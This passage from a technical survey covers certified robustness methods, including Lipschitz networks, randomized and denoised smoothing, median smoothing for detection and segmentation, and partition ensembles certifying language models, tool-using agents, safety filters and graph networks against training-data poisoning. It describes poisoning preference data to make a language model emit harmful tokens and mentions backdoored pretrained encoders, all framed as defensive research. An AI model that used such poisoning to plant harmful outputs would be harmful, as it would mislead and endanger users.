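Instead of bounding a network after training, a designer can build it from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The difference between two class scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ per unit of $\ell_2$ distance, so a prediction with scores $s_A$ for the winner and $s_B$ for the runner-up has the certified radius

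$$R = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Some methods compute a certificate from a single run of the network. Cullen and colleagues note that these methods can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing, but support fewer architectures and often certify smaller radii.

The restriction applies to every part of the design. A linear layer meets it if its weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning it rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. ReLU also meets it. An ordinary residual connection doesn't, because it adds a layer's input to its output, and the sum can change twice as fast as the input. Self-attention is worse because no single constant limits its slope over all inputs. Doubling a query and a key quadruples their score, so as the inputs grow, the score becomes more sensitive to changes in them.

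*LipNeXt* (2026) gives this as the reason designers can't simply use transformers to scale up Lipschitz networks. Earlier Lipschitz networks gained little from extra size, which the paper attributes partly to convolutions, because they are awkward to keep within the limit. Its own design replaces convolutions and attention with orthogonal matrices and a step that shifts features between neighbouring positions, so information can spread across the image without increasing distances. Certified accuracy was still improving in versions with billions of parameters. A Lipschitz certificate can therefore cover a very large network, but only if the network is designed for it.

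### The size of models in poisoning proofs

Certificates that track the training process have covered much smaller models. The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues has handled only linear models with at most about eleven parameters. Abstract Gradient Training has handled mostly small networks or the last layers of larger ones.

Widening a network loosens the interval bounds of Abstract Gradient Training but makes the kernel certificates of Mohgaonkar and colleagues more accurate. A network of ordinary width can therefore be too wide for useful interval bounds and still too narrow for the kernel certificates to be reliable. None of these experiments certified the full training of a modern convolutional network or transformer.

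### Smoothing needs a classifier that can handle noise

Randomized smoothing avoids all these derivations. According to Cullen and colleagues, the only changes come before the input layer and after the output layer. The theorem uses only vote shares, so a transformer is no harder to certify than a linear classifier, provided the transformer classifies noisy images correctly.

Smoothing certifies an image by counting a network's votes on noisy copies of it, so the network must classify noisy images well, and an ordinary one usually doesn't. Lin and colleagues smoothed ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, using noise of 0.5 on ImageNet. It has about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as the networks in the verification competition. When the transformer had trained only on clean images, smoothing certified 0.4% of images at radius zero. After training on noisy images, it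 certified 56.5% at radius zero and 45.4% at radius 0.5.

Somebody who can only query a finished classifier can't train it on noise. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) put a denoiser, a second network trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of the classifier. They trained the denoiser partly to make the classifier give the same answer on a cleaned image as on the original, because an image can look clean to a person and still confuse the classifier. The guarantee holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier. A poor denoiser lowers the vote share and therefore the radius, but it can't make the certificate false.

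Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to clean images of the form

$$\sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\;\text{noise},$$

with a different $a$ for each step of its process. To clean an image with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the certifier picks the step at which $(1-a)/a = \sigma^2$, multiplies the image by $\sqrt{a}$ and applies the model once. For $\sigma = 0.5$ on the same pixel scale, $a$ is 0.8. With a strong pretrained classifier behind it, this certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, about 30 points more than the earlier denoisers, without retraining either network. Each vote now requires running two large networks, though.

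A pretrained encoder, a network that turns images into general-purpose features, can also help. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) compares the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, with ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained from scratch. The comparison uses STL10, a set of photographs with ten classes and only 5,000 labelled training images. Both smoothed classifiers were about 61% accurate, but the average certified radius of correctly classified images was 0.625 with ResNet-18 and 1.482 with CLIP. The larger radius required fine-tuning the whole encoder. Training only a new last layer gave much worse results, probably because the frozen encoder had never learned to handle the noise that smoothing adds.

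### Does a faster method carry over to other networks?

Laplace-bridged smoothing, which predicts the votes from one run of the network, also seems to work on different backbones. Lin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with DenseNet-161 and EfficientNet-B0, two convolutional networks very different from their usual ResNet-110. Against $\ell_1$ changes of 0.5, they reported certified accuracy of 88.6% for DenseNet-161, 87.9% for EfficientNet-B0 and 86.1% for ResNet-110. At 3.0, the figures were 81.8%, 80.2% and 81.0%.

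These similar results are weak evidence of transfer because the certificates may not match the networks' true radii. The method relies on an approximation with no proven limit on its error, and Lin and colleagues give no counted votes for DenseNet-161 or EfficientNet-B0 to compare with. In another of their experiments, training ResNet-110 on noisy images greatly raised its certified accuracy when they counted votes, but slightly lowered the accuracy that the Laplace-bridged method reported. They explain that noise training brings the classes closer together and makes the approximation less accurate. The method isn't measuring what the smoothed classifier does, because it rated the network lower after the network had become much better at classifying noisy images.

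### Images and text together

Models that read both images and text raise a problem for smoothing that is unrelated to their size. Earlier work mostly treated them as image classifiers and handled the text as a vector of numbers. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a safety filter against an attacker who changes some words and moves the image by a limited $\ell_2$ distance. It focuses on cases where a harmless caption and a harmless picture are harmful together.

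Text and image need a joint certificate because changes that are harmless separately may succeed together. Suppose the filter calls 90% of noisy copies unsafe, and the worst change to the text or to the image alone lowers this to 60%. Neither change alone alters the majority vote, but both together might. The joint certificate therefore compares how likely each noisy combination of text and image is before and after the attack. In the worst case, the filter's "unsafe" answers all fall on the combinations whose likelihood the attack reduces by the largest factor. With text alone, many combinations have exactly the same ratio of likelihoods, which makes it awkward to set a cut-off between these combinations and the rest. Gaussian noise on the image spreads the ratios out, so the certifier can find the cut-off by searching over one number.

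The filter also doesn't need a majority. If it blocks an input whenever the unsafe share $p$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the radius for the image alone is

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right).$$

With $p = 0.9$, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from $1.28\sigma$ to $2.56\sigma$, but may block more harmless inputs.

The proof holds for any vision-language model, but the noise has to preserve the meaning that the model depends on. Delattre and colleagues compared their method with one that keeps random pieces of the image and text, using hateful memes whose image and text are harmful only together. The other method certified none of the memes at any piece size, because the unsafe share fell below the threshold. Its theorem was just as general, but the random deletions had evidently destroyed the link between image and text.

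### Pretrained encoders against poisoning

Partition ensembles also work with any backbone, subject to two practical conditions. Training must be repeatable, because the certificate assumes that a model's vote changes only if its share of the data changes. Fixing the random seeds may not be enough on a GPU, which can add numbers in a different order on each run and so round them differently. Each model must also reach good accuracy from a small share of the data, which is difficult for a large network trained from scratch.

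A pretrained encoder eases both conditions, since each model can be a single linear layer on fixed features. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2022 with bagging on the 5,000 labelled images of STL10. The certified size is the number of training images added, deleted or modified. They averaged this size over correctly classified test images only.

| Base model | Accuracy without attack (%) | Average certified poisoning size |
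|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on pixels | 35.2 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 from scratch | 55.9 | 2.8 |
| Linear layer on CLIP features | 97.9 | 68.8 |

The frozen CLIP encoder raised the average certificate to nearly 25 times that of ResNet-18, without any change to the theorem. Fine-tuning the whole encoder gave similar certificates but took far more time and storage, so the frozen encoder is the better choice here, although it did badly under noise. It also improved the accuracy of private training, another source of poisoning certificates. With a privacy limit of $\varepsilon = 1$, a linear layer on CLIP features was 95.6% accurate, compared with 14.2% for ResNet-18.

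Later results with pretrained features support the same conclusion, including the large label-flip certificates of Mohgaonkar and colleagues. However, their features were learned from the training images, so the guarantee covers only changes to labels. CLIP was trained on separate data, so the attacker in the STL10 experiments can alter both training images and labels without affecting the encoder.

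The certificate still assumes a fixed encoder, so it doesn't cover an attacker who poisoned the encoder's own training data. One poisoned encoder could change every vote in the ensemble. Such poisoning is a real risk because OpenAI collected CLIP's training pairs from the public internet, where outsiders can post images and captions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have shown poisoning and backdoor attacks on such encoders, but exclude these attacks from their threat model.

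In principle, a defender could also divide the pretraining data and train a separate encoder on each part. But a vote that certifies 68 insertions or deletions needs at least 136 models. The defender would have to run pretraining 136 times, each time on about 3 million of CLIP's 400 million pairs, and the resulting weaker encoders might no longer agree.

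## Can certificates be extended beyond classification?

Nearly all the certificates so far concern a model that picks one label from a short list. With few labels, many votes fall on the same one, the winner's lead shows how much an attacker has to change, and it is clear whether the answer has changed. Other tasks lack at least one of these properties. A model that predicts house prices gives a slightly different number for almost every noisy copy of its input, so a vote has no winner, and a change of one dollar hardly counts as a different answer. An object detector returns a list of boxes of varying length, and a segmentation model labels every pixel of an image. An agent's action changes the situation it faces next, and a language model can write more replies than anyone could list. Most certificates for these tasks turn the problem back into classification, which weakens the guarantee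 or requires more computation.

### Medians instead of averages

The simplest way to smooth a numeric output is to average it over many noisy copies of the input. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, explain why this gives poor certificates. Suppose the output always lies between $l$ and $u$, and its average under Gaussian noise is $g$. If the attacker moves the input by at most $\epsilon$, the average can rise as far as

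$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{g-l}{u-l}\right) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

and a matching formula limits how far it can fall. Take the left edge of a box in a picture 600 pixels wide, with an average position of 300, noise of 0.25 and an attack of 0.36. The average is then certain only to stay between 45 and 555. The range would be the same if every noisy copy gave exactly 300, because the certificate uses nothing but the average.

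Median smoothing uses the whole set of outputs. For any number $t$, whether the output lies below $t$ is a yes-or-no question, so the ordinary smoothing theorem limits how much the probability of "yes" can change. The median under attack therefore stays between two percentiles of the original outputs, $\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$. In the example, these are the 7.5th and the 92.5th. If they lie at 295 and 305, the attacker can't move the median out of that range. Because the certificate guarantees a range instead of an unchanged answer, the user has to decide how wide a range is acceptable.

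Bound propagation needs less conversion because it already computes ranges. Le and colleagues used it to bound the error in the images their radio decoder reconstructs. In tests with real radios, the largest average pixel error was 0.082 and the certified bound was 0.128, so the true worst case lies between the two.

The certified error depended heavily on how the interference was described. After the receiver corrects the signal, all its symbols are rotated by the same unknown angle. If the certifier gives each symbol its own interval, the proof must also cover impossible cases in which symbols rotate by different angles, just as intervals inside a network ignore the dependence between values. Describing the shared rotation with two numbers instead lowered the largest decoder's median certified error from 0.46 to 0.27.

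### Boxes in no fixed order

Chiang and colleagues used median smoothing to certify object detectors, which mark each object in a picture with a box and a label. They turned each detection into five numbers, four for the corners of the box and one for the label. The certifier takes the median of each number across many noisy copies of the picture, so each object has to be in the same place in every copy's list of detections. But a detector may list a dog first on one copy and a car first on the next, or miss the dog. Chiang and colleagues therefore sorted the boxes by their position in the picture and kept separate lists for each label and each region, so that missing a dog doesn't change the cars' places in their lists.

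The ranges for the four box coordinates give 16 extreme boxes. A detection counts as certified if the label can't change and each of these boxes overlaps the true box by more than half of the area the two boxes cover together.

The object detector YOLOv3 had an average precision of 48.7% on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. This score combines the share of objects found with the share of boxes that are right. Smoothing over 2,000 noisy copies of each image lowered it to 32.0%, and the certified score against attacks of size 0.36 was 4.2%. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector, the share of objects it found fell by only 1.1%, so they conclude that the bound is probably quite loose.

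Their attack was fairly weak, since it took 20 steps and estimated the direction of each step from only five noisy copies. But the conversion does add slack, because a missing box still shifts every later box on its own list, and the certifier combines the worst value of each coordinate even if no single attack could produce them all. More accurate detectors didn't help. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN both beat YOLOv3 without smoothing, but their certified scores were below 1.7%.

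### Two million pixels at once

A segmentation model assigns a label such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. If the certifier treats the whole map of labels as one answer, two noisy copies of an image almost never produce the same answer. If it certifies each pixel separately, the errors add up. A street photograph from the Cityscapes dataset has about 2.1 million pixels, so if each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error, about 2,000 of them could be wrong. A single radius for the whole picture would also be no larger than the radius of its least stable pixel.

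In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) let the model abstain on unstable pixels. It keeps a pixel's label only if that label's share of the votes exceeds a fixed threshold $\tau$. All the remaining pixels then have the same certified radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is 0.17 when $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$.

The fixed threshold also reduces the number of votes needed, because the certifier only has to rule out that each pixel's share is 75% or less, rather than estimate the share. To keep the chance of any error in the picture below 0.1%, the simplest correction allows each pixel an error chance of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. A label with a true share of 75% would win 100 votes out of 100 with probability about $3 \times 10^{-13}$, so 100 noisy copies are enough. A threshold of 95% takes about 420 unanimous votes. Fischer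 and colleagues used 100 copies for the lower threshold and 500 for the higher one, with a correction that becomes less strict as more pixels pass.

At the lower threshold, they certified the correct label for 88% of Cityscapes pixels and abstained on 11%. The same network without smoothing was 91% accurate, and an ordinary network was 97% accurate. Each picture took 93 seconds instead of half a second. These results look much better than those for object detection, but they cover only tiny attacks. A radius of 0.17 lets the attacker change one colour value by 43 levels out of 255, in a picture with 6.3 million such values. At a radius of 0.82, with the network running at a quarter of the resolution, accuracy was 77% and the model abstained on 20% of pixels.

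The published theorem is also slightly too strong. It rules out any change to a certified pixel's output under an attack within the radius. Such an attack can't replace the certified label with a wrong one, but it may make the model abstain. For example, it can reduce a share of 76% to just over 50%, which is still a majority but is below the 75% threshold. Ruling out abstention would require a share above 91%.

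Fischer and colleagues also segmented objects given as sets of points in space. The model abstained more often on these objects because noise can move a point from one part of an object to another, which changes the point's correct label.

Later methods keep the theorem but change what the labels represent. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives unstable pixels a coarser label instead of abstaining. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies maps that show which pixels influenced a classifier's decision.

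### Numbers and actions under poisoning

The median also converts regression into classification when the attacker poisons the training data. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) does this for partition ensembles and nearest-neighbour methods. Suppose 11 models trained on separate data predict the price of a house, and the owner wants to know whether poison could push the median above $330,000. Each prediction is a vote for "below" or "above". If nine are below, the attacker has to change four of them to move the median above $330,000, so the limit holds against any three insertions or deletions in the training data. If all 11 are below $400,000, that higher limit holds against five. The certificate can therefore cover more insertions or deletions if the user tolerates a larger error.

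*COPA* (2022) applies partition aggregation to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act from recordings of earlier behaviour. The framework has three ways of combining policies trained on separate data. For each, it certifies that the agent's action in a given state stays the same, and it gives a lower bound on the total reward. The reward bound is necessary because one changed action can lead the agent into states that the original run never visited, where the certificates for that run don't apply. This bound has to allow for every sequence of events that the poison could cause, and there are about a million sequences if two actions are possible at each of just 20 steps.

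Agents that keep learning while in use give an attacker more chances to react. In 2025, Bose and colleagues studied certificates against attackers who react in this way, with applications to training language models on human feedback.

### A changed reply and a harmful reply

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens. If 20 models each write a whole reply, they may well produce 20 different ones, so no reply has a lead to certify. Voting on single tokens restores the lead, but every token depends on the ones before it. If poison changes the third token, the certificates for all later tokens no longer apply, because they were computed for a reply containing the original third token.

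*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) solves this problem by having all the models vote on one token at a time. The winning token is added to the shared text before the next vote. If the vote count at each of the first ten positions can withstand three poisoned examples, three such examples can't change any of those ten tokens, because each vote still starts from the same text. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate among its tokens.

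They call this property stability. It is often stricter than necessary, since a reply that begins with "To" instead of "You" may be just as harmless. Their second property, validity, requires only that poison can't make the model produce a given harmful output. Suppose 20 models cast 9 votes for one harmless token, 8 for another, 2 for a third and 1 for a harmful one. Switching a single vote can change the winner, so the leading token has no stability certificate. But the attacker must switch at least six votes for the harmful token to win outright, so validity holds against five poisoned examples. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), finds how many votes the attacker must switch by repeatedly taking votes from whichever token is leading.

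For a harmful phrase, they again use the smallest certificate among the tokens. This is stricter than the definition requires, because an attacker who wants that exact phrase has to force every token in it. The largest certificate would therefore also be sound. Neither version covers a harmful reply worded differently, unless that wording is also on the list of forbidden outputs.

Voting after every token is slow. Each model can instead generate several tokens independently, and the models then vote on the whole phrase, but the votes are split among more candidates as the phrase gets longer.

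### Half a percent of the training data

The strongest result is for an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on each part. For the median test case, an attacker must insert or delete at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training set, to make the agent call another valid tool. Altering an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so an attacker who only alters examples must change at least 125, or 0.25%.

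With 500 voters, the maximum is 250, so at least half of the votes were nearly unanimous. The experiment also counts every other valid tool call as harmful, which makes validity nearly the same as stability here, and the ordinary vote count would have given about the same median. The result is strong mainly because choosing one of 150 tools is itself a classification problem.

The agent chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU raised the time per reply from 0.3 to 150 seconds. When the models shared their first 13 layers and differed only in the last three, the ensemble was six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163. As with pretrained encoders, the certificate doesn't cover poison in the original model.

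### Nine poisoned examples

Free text is harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker trained ensembles of 20 models on human judgements about which of two replies is better, again with one part of the data per model. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which nine poisoned examples can't change the first token (stability) and the percentage for which they can't turn it into a given harmful token (validity).

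| Model | Stability, vote count (%) | Stability, run-off (%) | Validity, each prompt alone (%) | Validity, prompts together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 45.5 | 62.0 | 54.8 | 99.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 9.6 | 42.4 | 26.2 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 22.5 | 53.9 | 38.6 | 92.6 |

The stability certificates covered very little text. Against one poisoned example, the vote count certified about six tokens on average and the run-off about eight. Against nine, both certified roughly one token or less. The validity certificates covered more text. Against nine poisoned examples, they covered eight or nine tokens when the certifier considered each prompt separately, and more than 21 when it considered the prompts together.

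The last column uses a collective certificate, in which the attacker must use the same poisoned models for every prompt. Ghitu and Wicker present it as evidence that validity stays above 90%, but its figures don't fit those in the previous column. For Gemma2-2B, the certificate for single prompts fails on 34% of prompts when the attacker controls seven of the 20 models. On each of those prompts, an attacker who controlled nine randomly chosen models would have a better than even chance of success. At least one set of nine must do as well as the average set, so a single attack can break at least 17% of all prompts. If both columns describe the same ensembles, a sound collective certificate could cover at most 83% of prompts.

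The cause may be the published optimisation problem. As printed, it allows the attacker to switch a model only if that model already votes for the harmful token, which is the wrong way round. The collective certificates for stability use a different formula, and their gain over the vote count was never more than about nine points.

Real attacks did much less damage than the sound certificates allow. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, which was enough to reach all 20 models and leave nothing certified. The attack succeeded in up to 48.9% of cases against a single model and in at most 5.7% against an ensemble.

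### A filter for pictures and captions

Certificates against evasion can cover a safety filter instead of the text a model writes. The filter has only two outputs, "safe" and "unsafe", so this avoids having to cover a huge number of possible replies. In the main test of their joint certificate for pictures and text, Delattre and colleagues let the attacker alter the picture and add a few tokens to the end of the text.

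Delattre and colleagues averaged the certificates over 100 harmful combinations of picture and text that at least one method could certify. Smoothing the picture alone gave a radius of 3.99, and smoothing the text alone covered 3.26 added tokens. The joint certificate was only slightly weaker on each, covering a radius of 3.76 together with one added token, and its largest text budget averaged 3.07 tokens. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average text budget fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for smoothing the text alone. They explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe.

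The radii are large partly because the filter has a very low threshold for blocking. It blocks an input if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe. With noise of 1, lowering the threshold from one half to this level adds 3.9 to the radius of every picture.

Certifying one input took about 500 seconds on a fast GPU, compared with 156 seconds for the picture alone. A joint certificate is also unnecessary for most dangerous inputs. In a broader safety benchmark of 1,680 examples, only 7.5% had parts that were harmless separately but harmful in combination.

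The same mathematics works for tables that mix numbers and categories. On census records, a linear classifier was certified up to a radius of 1.9 when the attacker could change only the numbers, and up to 0.75 when the attacker could also change two categories.

### When ignoring the graph works better

In a graph, the training examples are connected. A typical task is to classify scientific papers by subject, using their words, the citations between them and the known subjects of some papers. A graph neural network classifies each paper (a node) partly from its neighbours' features. If the network has two layers, one false citation (an edge) can affect the predictions for the papers at both ends and all their neighbours. The network is also trained on this graph, so a false edge can change the shared weights and therefore every prediction.

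Partition aggregation can limit this effect. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) assign each edge to one part by hashing the features of its two nodes. A false edge then reaches only one model and changes at most one vote per paper, however many papers it affects. They assign labels the same way, by hashing the labelled node's features.

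However, there is little data to divide. Cora-ML, a common test graph, has 2,810 papers in seven subjects, with 843 training labels and 7,981 edges. If the labels are split into 80 parts, each model gets about ten, and the accuracy of the vote drops from 79% to about 40%. If the edges are split into 50 parts, each model gets about 160 edges for all 2,810 papers.

Models that see almost no edges have to rely on each paper's own words. An ordinary network that uses only the words is 74% accurate on Cora-ML. False citations cannot affect it, so its certified accuracy is 74% against any number of them. The ensemble's accuracy falls below this level at about 30 parts even without an attack, and its certified accuracy can only decline from there. Gosch and colleagues found that PGNNCert, a partition method from 2025, performed worse than the network without edges on every graph they tested. Its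 certificates were sound, but a user worried about false edges would have done better to use the network without edges.

Their own method, ST-GPA, fills in the missing data within each part. To add labels, it first passes the known ones along the edges to nearby papers. It then trains a network, adds that network's most confident predictions as further labels, and trains again. To add edges, it trains a network on the part, links pairs of papers that this network confidently places in the same class, and trains a second network on the denser graph. The added data come only from the model's own part and from information the attacker can't change, so one poisoned label or edge still affects only one vote.

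This brought clean accuracy back to about 80% under label partitioning and 76% under edge partitioning. The edge-partitioning result is only two or three points above the accuracy of the network without edges on either main graph, so the certified benefit of using the citations is still small. On CiteSeer, another citation graph, even a standard graph network without partitioning was less accurate (67%) than the network without edges (70%).

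Certifying against false labels and false edges together works only on larger graphs. Small graphs can be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any usable accuracy is left after a single poisoned label or edge. The method also assumes that connected nodes usually belong to the same class. In artificial graphs, it began to help when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, a graph similar to Cora-ML, 81% do.

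On a two-class version of Cora-ML, ST-GPA's label certificates can be compared with those of an exact method, LabelCert, the kernel-based solver for very wide networks. When the attacker could flip 5% of the labels, LabelCert certified 68.7% of predictions and ST-GPA certified 66.5%. At 10%, LabelCert certified 32.6% and ST-GPA certified 36.2%. The comparison doesn't measure how loose ST-GPA's certificates are, because the two methods certify different models and ST-GPA's result at 5% varied by almost 18 points between runs. For edges, Gosch and colleagues tried an attack built for a single graph network on an ensemble of 800, and it had almost no effect. Nobody has yet designed an attack for such ensembles, so we don't know how loose their certificates are.
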